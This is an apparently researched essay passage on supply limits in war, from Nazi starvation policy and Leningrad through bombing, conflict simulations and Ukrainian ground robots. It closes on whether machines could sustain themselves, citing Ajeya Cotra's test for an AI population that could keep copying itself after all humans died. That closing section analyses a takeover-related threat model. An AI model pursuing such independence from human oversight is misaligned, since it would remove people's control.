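Food shortage made the policy attractive, but German planners chose who would starve. The historian Christian Gerlach has emphasised the food crisis as a motive for German killing. The planners also regarded Slavs and Jews as worth less than Germans, and gave Soviet civilians the lowest priority for food before they knew how large the harvest would be. Another government facing the same shortage might have cut everyone's rations or not invaded.

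The Germans never carried out the plan in full. They had too few troops to seal off every city, and people walked into the countryside to trade belongings for food. The occupiers also came to need workers and crops. Prisoners of war could not leave to look for food, and about two million had died by February 1942. At the Orsha meeting in November 1941, the army's quartermaster general said that prisoners who did not work would have to starve. Timothy Snyder, in *Bloodlands* (2010), estimates that the German occupiers starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens, including prisoners and the dead of Leningrad.

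The siege of Leningrad killed so many people partly because the Germans stopped short of the city. They cut the last land route on 8 September 1941 and soon sent most of their tanks to the Moscow front. Hitler did not want the city to surrender, because Germany would then have had to feed its people. By late November, office workers, dependants and children were getting 125 grams of bread a day, less than a tenth by weight of the food a marching soldier needs. Trucks crossing frozen Lake Ladoga brought in some food and took people out, but hundreds of thousands died that winter.

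About 2.5 million people were in Leningrad when the siege began. Giving each of them half a kilogram of food a day would have taken 1,250 tonnes, or about three German supply trains. This would have been a heavy demand on railways that could not even supply the German army. But Germany's leaders intended to destroy the city regardless of the shortage, and they did not try to deliver even part of this food.

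The siege of Leningrad still depended on supply. Starving a city takes fewer soldiers than storming it, but the German and Finnish troops had to eat and hold their lines for well over two years. The blockade weakened when the Red Army opened a narrow land route in January 1943.

### Destruction without occupied ground

Bombers can kill people far beyond the reach of any ground army. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 279 American B-29s burned much of eastern Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people, and perhaps more than 100,000. They dropped about 1,700 tons of bombs, roughly the weight of supplies that the single-track railway to Atlanta delivered in a day in 1864, though that figure excludes the aircraft's fuel. Allied bombing of Germany killed between 300,000 and 600,000 people during the war, many of them before any Allied soldier reached the German border.

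These bombers still needed bases and fuel. When B-29s first attacked Japan from China, the Americans had to fly in the fuel over the Himalayas, and each raid took several supply flights per bomber. The Americans could not destroy Japanese cities on a large scale until they had captured the Mariana Islands, some 1,500 miles from Tokyo, where ships could unload fuel and bombs.

Nuclear weapons greatly reduced the weight an attacker had to deliver. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki each used one bomb, carried by one bomber, and together killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Japan surrendered before any Allied army had landed on its main islands. The United States then occupied the country with several hundred thousand troops, whom it supplied by sea.

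A land-based nuclear missile carries all its own fuel and does not come back, so it needs no depots, escorts or replacements along the way. It can cross 10,000 km in about half an hour and, unlike a fleet of trucks, delivers the same load anywhere within its range. The scale of the attack depends on how many missiles the attacker has built, how many survive until launch and how many reach their targets.

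Estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war vary widely. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a nuclear war between the United States and Russia in which 34 million people died in the first few hours. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled a larger exchange that killed 360 million people directly. They estimated that soot from burning cities would then block so much sunlight that more than five billion people could starve, most of them in countries that had not been attacked. The starvation estimate depends on how much soot would rise into the stratosphere, which other researchers dispute, and on how governments would share the remaining food.

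A country could be destroyed without any army advancing into it, but ruling what remained would still take an army and years of supplies. Supply therefore limits conquerors most in holding distant territory and least in destroying it. When an army does advance, a shortage can even increase civilian deaths, because soldiers who cannot get food from home may take it from people who have nothing else to eat.

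## Statistical, laboratory and simulation studies of distance and conquest

Researchers who study distance and war statistically usually compare pairs of states. For each pair, they record how strong the two states were, how far apart they lay, and whether either threatened or used force against the other. They then estimate how the chance of conflict changes with distance when other factors stay the same. This method doesn't require them to decide why any one army stopped, and it gives years without conflict as much weight as years with famous disasters.

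Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* treats conflict like gravity, so that large states close together are the most likely to fight. Hegre argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict between states than any other factor identified in studies of pairs of states. Not all of this comes from supply, since neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

Wars that governments avoid because of distance appear in the data as years of peace, so distance looks important in studies of where states fight. Studies of who wins understate the effect of distance, because the distant wars that do happen are mostly ones the attacker thought it could manage.

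### How far states send their forces

Markowitz and Fariss (2013), in *Going the Distance*, tested whether states send forces further from home, and more often, when doing so gets cheaper. They studied the international system as a whole from 1870 to 1936 and every militarised dispute between states from 1870 to 2000. They found that how far and how often states sent forces depended on the cost.

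The system-wide evidence is hard to interpret because steamships, telegraphs, national incomes and colonial empires all grew in the same decades. Data on individual disputes are more useful, since they include rich and poor states at the same date. But a militarised dispute can be as small as a show of force by one warship, which takes far less supply than conquering a province. Measuring distance in kilometres also ignores how much easier supply is by sea. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, object more generally to treating all kinds of military power as interchangeable.

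Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006), in *The Death of Distance?*, found that distance still influenced disputes and wars between states even though travel and communication had become cheaper. It affected highly globalised states as much as others. They also concluded that territorial disputes alone did not explain the pattern.

They attribute this to relative costs, which need not change when everything gets cheaper. Suppose it costs ten times as much to send a brigade 4,000 km as 400 km. If both costs fall by half, the distant target is still ten times as expensive. Every state can then reach further, but its neighbours are still the easiest to attack.

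This is compatible with Markowitz and Fariss's findings, but we can learn little from it about whether distance still protects weak states. A general fall in transport costs could remove that protection even if most wars still took place between neighbours.

Distance also complicates an old argument about whether states fight more when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) argues that researchers who leave out the loss-of-strength gradient misjudge relative power. In the earlier example with the 4-point gradient, the two states are equal 1,250 km from the stronger capital, but at 750 km the stronger side has 70 points and the weaker 30. A study that compared only their strengths at home would record the same imbalance in both places.

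Correcting for this means choosing a figure for the gradient, and the choice may affect whether equality or inequality looks more dangerous.

### When both sides have the same technology

Boulding came to think that modern transport and missiles were flattening the gradient. President George W. Bush also suggested that distance mattered less, and this view became an argument for bringing American forces home from overseas bases. Critics reply that war is competitive, so rivals acquire the same technology. They add that great powers decline, so a state that has the resources to overcome distance today may later lack them.

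But technology that both sides share can still favor one side. In the earlier example, flattening the gradient for both sides let the stronger state conquer the weaker one. To protect its capital, the weaker state needs technology that makes the attacker lose more strength on the way.

Anti-access weapons, which threaten ships, aircraft and bases at long range, are meant to have this effect. The political scientists Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke argue in *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, an article for the website 19FortyFive, that these weapons and satellite surveillance have made it harder to send forces against a well-equipped enemy. They acknowledge that other scholars, including Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich, think the effect has been exaggerated.

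New, faster transport also replaces older transport more slowly than one might expect. In 1990 aircraft could reach the Persian Gulf within a day, but ships still carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo sent there for the war against Iraq.

### American wars far from home

American military results have worsened over time. Hulme and Gartzke argue in *The Tyranny of Distance* that the United States has been fighting further from home, and that distance is the best predictor of how its conflicts turn out. Observers most often blame the decline on the growth of civil wars and insurgencies since 1945, but Hulme and Gartzke still found a decline when they excluded conflicts within states.

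The finding that distance is the best predictor does not show how much worse the results get with each extra thousand kilometres. The study also covers only one country, whose enemies, aims and weapons changed as its wars moved further away. The United States defeated Japan across the Pacific in 1945 and failed in Vietnam three decades later, across the same ocean and with better transport.

Hulme and Gartzke attribute the effect only partly to supply. They think distance also reduces a country's interest in winning and its knowledge of the enemy. In Vietnam, the United States could deliver overwhelming force, but its public cared less about the outcome than the Vietnamese did. In Korea in 1950, American commanders advanced north without recognising the signs that China would intervene. According to 19FortyFive, all three problems could affect a war over Taiwan, which lies about 100 miles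 from mainland China and more than 7,000 from the United States.

Distance can weaken troops for domestic reasons too. Some rulers protect themselves against coups by setting rival armed forces against one another. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that this practice affects how much government troops' performance declines with distance from the capital.

Better supply would therefore achieve less than the statistical link between distance and defeat suggests. An army with unlimited fuel might still misread its enemy, and its government might still lose interest in the war.

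### How often states take territory

Between 1816 and 2025, forcible transfers of territory between independent states came in clusters, including around the two world wars. They became much rarer after 1945, especially relative to the growing number of neighbouring states. Later conquests also more often involved small or remote places, such as islands. Russia's seizures in Ukraine are unusual because they cover large areas that other countries recognise as Ukrainian.

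This record counts conquests, annexations, occupations and transfers under threat. It leaves out most colonial conquest, because the victims were often not recognised as independent states. A simple count also gives an island the same weight as a large province, so it is a better measure of how often states took land than of how much they took.

Trucks, ships and aircraft improved after 1945, yet conquest became rarer. If supply had been the main constraint on conquest, it should have become more common. Researchers have proposed several other explanations. Industrial and service economies depend less on land, trade gives states access to resources they don't control, and democracies may gain less from expansion. Nuclear weapons made major wars more dangerous. The United Nations Charter prohibited taking territory by force, and the United States sometimes enforced that rule. These changes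 happened over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Most governments also have no active territorial claim to pursue. In 2025, about 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs, about 7 percent, had an active dispute in which either side had threatened or used force in the previous twenty years. Cheaper supply would make conquest easier for states without an active claim, but would not by itself give them a reason to attempt it.

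Transport may still have helped determine where borders settled. Allen (2022), in *The Topography of Nations*, built a mathematical model in which stable borders depend on how efficiently states can move resources. Given detailed geographical data for Europe, the model predicted borders close to the actual ones. However, mountains and seas also separate languages and make good defensive lines, so the match does not prove that transport determined the borders.

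### A laboratory contest over territory

An experiment can change the cost of conflict while keeping everything else the same. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's gradient by combining the cost of using force at a distance with economies of scale in producing violence. The model predicts where two sides will fight and where one will hold ground unopposed. The paper's experiment varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict, which does not depend on how much force a side then uses.

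Suppose a piece of land is worth 10 points and the more distant side has a 30 percent chance of winning it. That side can expect to gain 3 points before costs, so it does better to enter the contest if entering costs 1 point and to stay away if entering costs 4. If it stays away, the nearer side keeps the land without a fight.

As the model predicted, higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely, and the median participant behaved much as the theory predicts for a rational player. The result suggests that lowering the fixed costs of conflict would increase the amount of contested ground, but it does not show that the attacker would win more of it.

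The experiment changed the cost of entry, so it did not directly test the effect of a flatter gradient. The researchers told participants the rules, whereas governments have to guess what a war will cost. Participants also did not risk death or the loss of their country.

### Conquest in a simulated world

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted violent conflicts between 1820 and 1945 by the number of people they killed. He found 188 with roughly a thousand deaths, 63 with ten thousand, 24 with a hundred thousand, five with a million, and two with ten million, which were the world wars. The number of conflicts falls by a similar factor each time the deaths increase tenfold. This pattern, called a power law, has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous wars are rare but much more common than they would be if war sizes clustered around an average.

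Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, tried to reproduce this pattern in a simulated world, a grid of 2,500 squares divided among about 200 states at the start. Each state collects resources from its squares and divides them among its borders. A state usually attacks when it has at least three times its neighbour's strength at the place of fighting, after allowing for the distance from each side's capital.

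A state normally considers an unprovoked attack in one period out of a hundred, but it considers one in every period once a neighbour is fighting. A state that commits resources to one border has fewer for the others. Winners gain land and resources, while a state that loses its capital breaks up into single squares that stronger neighbours can attack. One conquest can therefore lead to others until the remaining states deter each other or the conquerors reach the limits of their infrastructure.

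In the published model, a state can use less of its strength the farther it fights from its capital. At the start, it can use about 90 percent one square away, 15 percent at five squares and 11 percent at ten. Technological change then lets states use more of their strength at a distance. Suppose a larger state can put five times as many resources on a border as its neighbour, and they fight five squares from the larger state's capital and one from the neighbour's. At first, the larger state is slightly weaker there. If both states later have the best technology, it is almost five times as strong and will probably attack.

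The simulation therefore supports the point that shared technology can help the stronger side. States also adopt improvements at different times, so neighbours can remain unequal for a long time. Each state has a one in 10,000 chance per period of catching up with the latest technology. Even a state that survives all 10,000 periods has only about a 63 percent chance of ever doing so.

Cederman ran the model fifteen times with the full outward shift, fifteen with half of it and fifteen with none. The table gives the median results for wars. The strength figures are for states that have adopted the final technology.

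| Outward shift of the curve | Strength left ten squares from the capital | Largest war compared with the smallest counted | Wars per run | Drop in frequency when war size rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 percent | 25 times | 132 | 21-fold |
| 10 squares | 67 percent | 5,000 times | 267 | 4.2-fold |
| 20 squares | 92 percent | 16,000 times | 204 | 3.5-fold |

With no shift, the pattern stopped resembling a power law, so the last figure in that row is only a rough summary. For actual wars between states from 1820 to 1997, the drop was about 2.6-fold.

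Weakening the limits of distance made very large wars possible in the simulated world. Most of the increase in size came with the first half of the shift. The full shift produced fewer wars in total than half of it did. In one typical run with the full shift, conquest reduced the number of states from 205 to 35.

Part of the increase in war size comes from how Cederman measured it. Each period of fighting destroys a tenth of the resources on that border, so wars between richer states count as larger. But even the most distant provinces provide 10 percent of their resources at the start, so better technology could raise the total at most tenfold. Wars must also have spread further or lasted longer, because the ratio between the largest and smallest wars rose more than 600-fold.

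In Cederman's simulation, longer reach produced huge wars only when neighbours also took advantage of one another's fighting. When he kept the full shift in reach but stopped states from reacting to nearby wars, there were 696 wars per run and very large ones became much rarer.

When Cederman made states in his model willing to attack with 2.5 times their opponent's strength instead of three, the full shift would have merged the fighting into one great war, so he used half the shift. He acknowledges that he had to adjust the settings considerably to produce a realistic pattern. The model is therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is.

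The model also does not isolate supply, because the same curve determines how much strength a state can send to a border and how much it can collect from a province. Better trucks might let an army reach a distant province without making the people there pay taxes. The model leaves out alliances, sea power and organised secession. Alliances could spread a war or deter it, while secession could break up an empire before it became large enough to dominate its neighbours.

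Other changes can produce large wars without any improvement in transport. In an earlier version of the model, described in Cederman's *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (2001), the distance curve stayed fixed and technology made states readier to attack. Larger changes in readiness again produced a heavier tail in the distribution of war sizes. Cederman noted that the loss of strength with distance played a very important part in slowing conquest.

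### Whether real wars grow in the same way

*War Did Make States*, by Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, studied Europe between 1490 and 1790 and found that states that grew through war tended to grow more afterwards. This is some evidence for one part of the simulation, that conquest leads to further conquest, but it does not show that transport caused the growth.

Very large wars became relatively more common after the French Revolution. In a 2008 presentation, *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence*, Cederman compared wars between great powers before and after 1789. A tenfold increase in deaths made a war of at least that size about 4.9 times less likely before 1789, but only about 2.5 times less likely afterwards. Cederman suggested that nationalism caused this change by helping governments raise more resources and making them more willing to take risks. The later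 period also includes railways, trucks and both world wars, so the comparison can't separate the effect of nationalism from that of better transport.

Wars can also grow without spreading across more territory, because two armies can escalate the fighting along a front that hardly moves. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied detailed records of civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that changes in the intensity of fighting during a war play a fundamental part in making some wars very large.

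The historical record is too short to settle how the largest wars depend on distance. Only seven of Richardson's 282 conflicts fall into the categories of a million deaths or more. Clauset (2020) explains that Richardson's model assumes the rules generating wars stay the same over time, and that researchers still disagree about whether they have changed. Cederman's simulation cannot settle this, partly because its states cannot learn to trust each other. Cederman gives France and Germany as an example of two states that did, and they have not fought since 1945 even though moving an army between them has become much easier.

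## Supply and robots in the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

In November 2021, the American online defence magazine War on the Rocks published *Feeding the Bear*, in which the US Army officer Alex Vershinin estimated how far Russian trucks could support an advance. Three months later, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and sent columns towards Kyiv. Historians usually work out an army's supply limits after its offensive has failed, but Vershinin published his estimate before the invasion began.

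### The advance on Kyiv

Vershinin assumed that a truck averages 45 miles an hour and takes an hour to load and another to unload. On those assumptions, it can make three trips a day to troops 45 miles away, two at 90 miles and one at 180. A fleet that can just meet an army's needs at 45 miles would therefore fall a third short at 90 miles and two thirds short at 180.

Vershinin concluded that Russia had too few trucks to supply an army more than 90 miles beyond its depots. To reach 180 miles, each army's supply brigade would need 400 trucks, twice as many as it had. Rocket artillery made the shortage worse. One launcher's reload fills a truck, and an army had 56 to 90 launchers, so replacing one volley would occupy about half of the brigade's general cargo trucks.

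Russia relied on railways to make up for this. It had ten brigades of railway troops, which no Western army had, to guard, build and repair track. But preparing a site where trains can safely unload ammunition takes one to three days, and repairing bridges takes longer. Vershinin, who was mainly writing about Poland and the Baltic states, expected a long Russian advance to need pauses.

The shortest roads from Belarus to Kyiv are roughly 90 miles long, so trucks could just about supply the main attacking force. The columns that crossed the Russian border near Sumy had about 200 miles to go. On 12 March 2022 the historian Phillips O'Brien, quoted in The Bulwark, described the map of Russian gains as "almost equidistant road-linked thrusts" and connected this pattern with the 90-mile limit. A shortage of trucks would produce that pattern, but so could defenders who stopped each column at a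 similar depth.

Vershinin returned to the question that month in the Modern War Institute's *Russia's logistical problems may slow down Russia's advance*, attributing some of the delays to Ukrainian resistance, especially around Kharkiv, and others to supply. Vershinin thought the supply problems were unlikely to be fatal to the invasion. That forecast held for the invasion as a whole but not for the attack on Kyiv, which Russia gave up after about four weeks of fighting. Russia moved its troops to the east and southeast, where its armies kept advancing.

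Several early studies blamed supply for much of Russia's failure. Ti (2022), in *Russian Military Logistics*, called critical deficiencies in supply a leading cause of Russia's operational failures. The American research institute RAND concluded that Russia's inability to carry out even basic supply work had partly led to its failure on the battlefield. RAND also expected that Russia could not sustain a long war under economic sanctions or make enough equipment to keep its army in the field, but Russia was still attacking more than four years later.

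Military Strategy Magazine's *Soviet Theory Forgotten* places the culmination of the first offensive at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. The fighting there began on the first day, too early for long supply routes to have caused shortages. If Hostomel was the turning point, Russia's main error was expecting Ukraine to give in quickly. That expectation would also have made the supply problem worse, as a similar one did for Germany in 1941. The Kyiv campaign is therefore consistent with Vershinin's estimate but is not a clean test of it.

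### The last kilometres to the front

Since the end of 2022 the front has moved slowly, and both armies have mostly fought within reach of their own railways and depots. By Vershinin's arithmetic, they should have been easy to supply. Supply is now difficult because cheap drones, which a pilot steers into a vehicle or a person using an onboard camera, have made almost any movement near the front dangerous.

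Large trucks take supplies for Ukrainian positions to distribution points in the rear. Soldiers then transfer them to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Bidochko (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Drones force units to scatter and dig in, so the units need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials just as deliveries become harder. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

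Robot Today's *Future warfare unmanned ground vehicles from logistics mules to front line robots* quotes the Ukrainian robot developer Vadym Poritskyi, who put the width of this dangerous zone at 20 km and predicted that it would reach 50 km by late 2026, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast. A wider zone means fewer deliveries per vehicle. If drones destroyed 1 percent of vehicles on every kilometre of road, in both directions, a vehicle would make an average of about five deliveries on a 10 km route before being destroyed, about two and a half on a 20 km route, and about one on a 50 km route.

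An army in this position can run short of supplies even when a full depot is nearby. Boulding's straight line fits this poorly because much of the loss occurs in the last 20 km. Moving the railhead forward helps little if drones can reach the new one too.

### Strikes far behind the front

Ukraine also uses drones against the other end of the supply route. In November 2026 nearly half of its recorded strikes deep inside Russia hit the oil and gas industry, and they affected about 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). Some targets were in Bashkortostan and Tatarstan, more than 1,100 km from the border.

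Refineries counted as "affected" may still be operating. Hill (2026), in the 7 December issue of the newsletter *Ukraine Update*, cites an analysis by Michael Bohnert, who found that Russia still had enough diesel to meet demand. Gasoline was seriously short, but diesel matters more to the army and the economy. The refinery strikes had therefore imposed large costs without yet depriving the front of its main fuel. The campaign also depends on politics. Hill reports that only 20 of Ukraine's 60 strikes in October hit oil and gas targets, partly because Ukraine had stopped attacking oil for two weeks at President Trump's request.

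Ukraine has also attacked Russian supply ships far from the war. On 22 November its naval drones sank a Russian warship near Benghazi in Libya and struck the *Angara*, which carried military cargo for Russia. The Institute for the Study of War describes the attack in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026). Ukraine's security service said it had launched seven drone boats from a larger vessel.

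Such attacks steepen Boulding's gradient for the side whose supplies have further to travel. Wrecking the French railways in the Second World War took fleets of heavy bombers, but Ukraine now reaches refineries deep inside Russia with drones that do not have to return.

### What ground robots carry

Both armies have responded by taking people out of the vehicles. A ground robot is usually a small wheeled or tracked carrier that an operator drives by remote control. In Ukraine, most of them carry supplies forward and bring back the wounded and the dead. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade involve supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat.

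Ukraine's defence ministry counts the supply and evacuation missions carried out by ground robots every month. Ukrinform, the state news agency, reported in *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) that the monthly total had exceeded 30,000 for the first time.

| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| April | 11,028 |
| July | 19,935 |
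| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

Units record each mission in the army's DELTA computer system, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, verify the records. This makes the figures more reliable than manufacturers' claims. But the amount of cargo varies from mission to mission, and part of the recorded growth may come from better recording.

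Some units depend heavily on robots. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment uses them for up to 90 percent of its deliveries. In November, a battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80 percent of front-line supply in the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a colonel who put the share in another brigade at 70 percent. These estimates come from officers in units known for using robots, so the army-wide average is probably lower. The percentages also cover only the end of the route, after trucks and trains have done most of the hauling.

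Robots deliver small tonnages by the standards of earlier wars. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The later figure is about 10 tons a day, or two loads for the trucks in the earlier example. Across Ukraine, robots made about 1,000 trips a day in October along a front of some 1,200 km. At 200 kg a trip, they would have moved about 200 tonnes a day, a tenth of what the army in the truck example needed to keep attacking.

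Small loads can still keep scattered infantry alive. A robot can bring a few people in a dugout enough water, food, batteries and ammunition for days. Heavy aerial drones deliver almost everything to some of the positions closest to the enemy. An armoured division in a fast advance would need far more than either could bring.

Robots are also slow. One Termit, a Ukrainian tracked model, made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or nearly five hours a trip. In March 2026 a robot called Bizon took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk from about 12 km away. On the way, the robot was hit by a drone and briefly lost contact with its operators, but the soldier survived.

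Mines, drones, gunfire, rough ground and broken radio links destroy many robots. In one rescue, Ukrainian troops lost six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. That case is a poor guide to the general loss rate, because armies publicise extraordinary rescues more than ordinary deliveries.

*Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026. If deliveries were even through the year, the missions logged by the end of October would average only about four per robot. Heavy losses could explain this, but so could late deliveries, robots in storage and unrecorded trips.

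The Russians lose many robots too. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year, and that the losses were forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. But the Ukrainian General Staff's count was only 3,213 for the whole war (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that drones damaged without destroying. Either way, using robots did not make deliveries safe, though an attack on one no longer killed a driver.

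### The people behind the robots

The clearest benefit of automation in the war is that units can send robots instead of supply parties, which exposes fewer soldiers to drones and mines. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. How much robots reduce casualties is uncertain. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* says the Ukrainian General Staff has reported a reduction of up to 30 percent, but War on the Rocks explains that this figure comes from a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated what systematic use of robots could achieve in the units they support.

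Much of the human work has moved to the rear. Reuters journalists visited NC13, a robot unit of the Third Army Corps, for The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. They found mechanics preparing machines in a workshop and operators driving them by hand controller from a command centre. Other soldiers load cargo, charge batteries and plan routes, and factory workers build replacements. Manufacturers use different parts and controls, which makes a large fleet harder to repair and run.

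Communications are a weak point because an operator who loses the link also loses control of the robot. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* identifies a stable connection, reliability and survivability as more immediate problems than full autonomy. Greater autonomy would help a robot keep driving when the enemy jams its signal, but someone would still have to load and repair it.

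Robots also struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or building as infantry can. But one robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. Most of the corps would still be human if it met that target.

The same machines can attack supply routes. NC13 blew up a bridge that the Russians used for supplies by having a robot pull a trailer with three bombs onto it. A defender with cheap drones and robots can therefore force an attacker to spend more on protecting and replacing its supply vehicles, even if they have no drivers. Automation reduces the number of lives lost per delivery, but it may increase the number of vehicles an army has to build.

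In 2026, a Ukrainian force with many robots attacked near Lyman in Operation Vivaldi. The Third Army Corps said it had regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements by mid-October. Over several months, the Ukrainians pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 km, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). Christopher Tuck of King's College London called the offensive a local operational success, not a decisive change in the war. The advance was shorter than the 20 km zone that Poritskyi described, so it offers little evidence of how robots would supply a deep offensive.

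### Had Russia's autumn offensive culminated?

In autumn 2026 Russia tried to break through in the Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region it had spent years trying to conquer. The fighting centred on Dobropillia, a small town with roads leading north and east to other Ukrainian defences. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, the analyst Ivan Torres, writing as Jomini of the West (2026), judged with moderate confidence that the offensive was 80 to 95 percent likely to have culminated by the end of November.

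Torres had listed four developments that would lower the estimate, and then checked each against the data for 24–30 November.

| What would lower the estimate | What Torres found |
|---|---|
| A threat to the road north from Dobropillia | The nearest Russian-held ground was still 1.4 km away |
| Wider Russian footholds on the road to Kramatorsk | Russia still held 0.2 km of the road |
| A firm Russian presence in Dobropillia | Russian assault groups had probably gone; Russian-held ground was 1.7 km from the centre |
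| A Russian net gain across the Donbas | Russia had a net loss of 7.31 square kilometres, its sixth weekly loss in a row |

Russian attacks had also become less frequent. Ground engagements averaged 147 a day, down from 179 the week before, and fell to 100 on 30 November.

Other evidence suggested the opposite. That week Russia gained 7.3 square kilometres along its two lines of advance towards Dobropillia and Druzhkivka, more than twice its recent weekly average there. It also gained about 14 square kilometres north and northeast of Kharkiv. Ukraine gained nothing, after taking 61 square kilometres in the previous three weeks. Russia's losses in the Donbas were around Kupiansk and Lyman, away from the main attack. The ground was also beginning to freeze, which would make it easier for vehicles to move.

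Stating the conditions in advance is a good answer to the complaint that analysts can recognise culmination only afterwards, because it allowed the judgment to be proved wrong. Torres also reported that one of the October judgments had failed its own test. But the four conditions are narrower than the conclusion. Three concern a single town and its roads, and all four measure ground rather than how many fresh troops, vehicles or shells Russia had left. An army that had stopped to prepare another attack could therefore have passed the same test.

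The Institute for the Study of War's assessments fit Torres's account. According to EconoTimes, the institute found that Russia lost more territory than it gained in October, for the second month in a row, and that Operation Vivaldi had defeated a planned Russian attempt to surround Ukrainian forces near Lyman. These findings show that the Russian advance was failing, but not whether Russia could try again, and ground lost near Lyman is weak evidence about the strength of the attack at Dobropillia.

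The later reports disagree about Russia's reserves, which matter most for answering that question. Meduza reported on 2 December that Russia had not broken through, but that both armies were prepared to send more reserves to the area. LB.ua's *Мінус 88 км і полк на добу* (2026), an openly partisan Ukrainian article from 8 December, argues that Russia had no reserves left because its losses exceeded recruitment and were still rising. Outsiders cannot easily check either army's manpower, but if the article is right, Russia's offensive was running out of soldiers more than fuel or trucks.

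Ukraine did not look ready to exploit the halt on a large scale. *Collapse of Russia's Strategic Objectives* (Revishvili, 2026), a discussion with Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of Ukraine's Center group of forces, describes stabilisation as Ukraine's immediate priority. Torres thought Ukraine's own November ground operations had probably paused.

By NATO's definition, the Russian offensive had probably culminated, because it no longer seemed able to continue under the conditions of late November. Much less evidence suggests that it had culminated in Clausewitz's sense. Russia was losing a few square kilometres a week, while Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kharkiv region in September 2022 had recovered thousands within days. A Russian army that could no longer advance on Dobropillia might still have been strong enough to defend nearly everything it had taken.

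Torres's judgment also covers only the autumn offensive, so a Russian attack later in the winter would not necessarily prove it wrong. Analysts could reasonably call an attack with new troops after a long halt a new offensive. But if the same forces resumed their attacks within a few weeks, the November halt would look more like an operational pause.

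## Whether machines could produce and maintain themselves

The robots that carry supplies in Ukraine depend on operators, mechanics and factory workers. Self-sustaining machine logistics would need none of them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for a very similar property in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

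To pass that test, machines would have to mine ores, quartz and fuel and refine them into metals, silicon and chemicals. They would have to build power stations, keep them running, and make motors, bearings, cables and computer chips, along with the machines that make those things. They would also have to assemble the parts, move them between sites and repair whatever broke. These jobs depend on one another, since a chip plant needs electricity and a power station needs chips.

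Even staying the same size would take constant work, because buildings, power lines and chips all decay. Cotra points out that AI systems could multiply for a while by running more efficiently on the chips they already had. Eventually they would need new chips, and then more mines and power stations.

### How much of itself a system can make

A production system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. Suppose a system makes a share *c* of its own mass and imports the rest, *I* tonnes a year. Each tonne it builds uses 1 − *c* tonnes of imports, so it can build at most *I*/(1 − *c*) tonnes a year. The table shows this limit for imports of 4,000 tonnes a year.

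| Closure | Most it can build in a year (tonnes) | Largest system it can maintain if a tenth wears out each year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 96% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 99% | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 99.9% | 4 million | 40 million |

If imports stay fixed, growth slows and then stops, because a larger system needs more of its output for repairs. To keep doubling, the system has to keep doubling its imports or make a larger share of its own parts.

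With no imports, any system below full closure stops building when its stock of imported parts runs out. At 96% closure, 4,000 tonnes of these parts are enough to build 100,000 tonnes of machinery. A million-tonne system that loses a tenth of its mass each year would use up that stock in one year on repairs alone. It could salvage parts from scrapped machines, but only those that had not worn out.

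Mass is a poor guide to how hard the last few percent would be. A truck that lacks only its control chips may be 99.9% complete by weight, but it won't start. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on designs for a factory on the Moon, used the term "vitamin parts" for parts that would have to be imported, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They reported earlier estimates that space factories could reach 90–96% closure, but those factories did not have to copy themselves.

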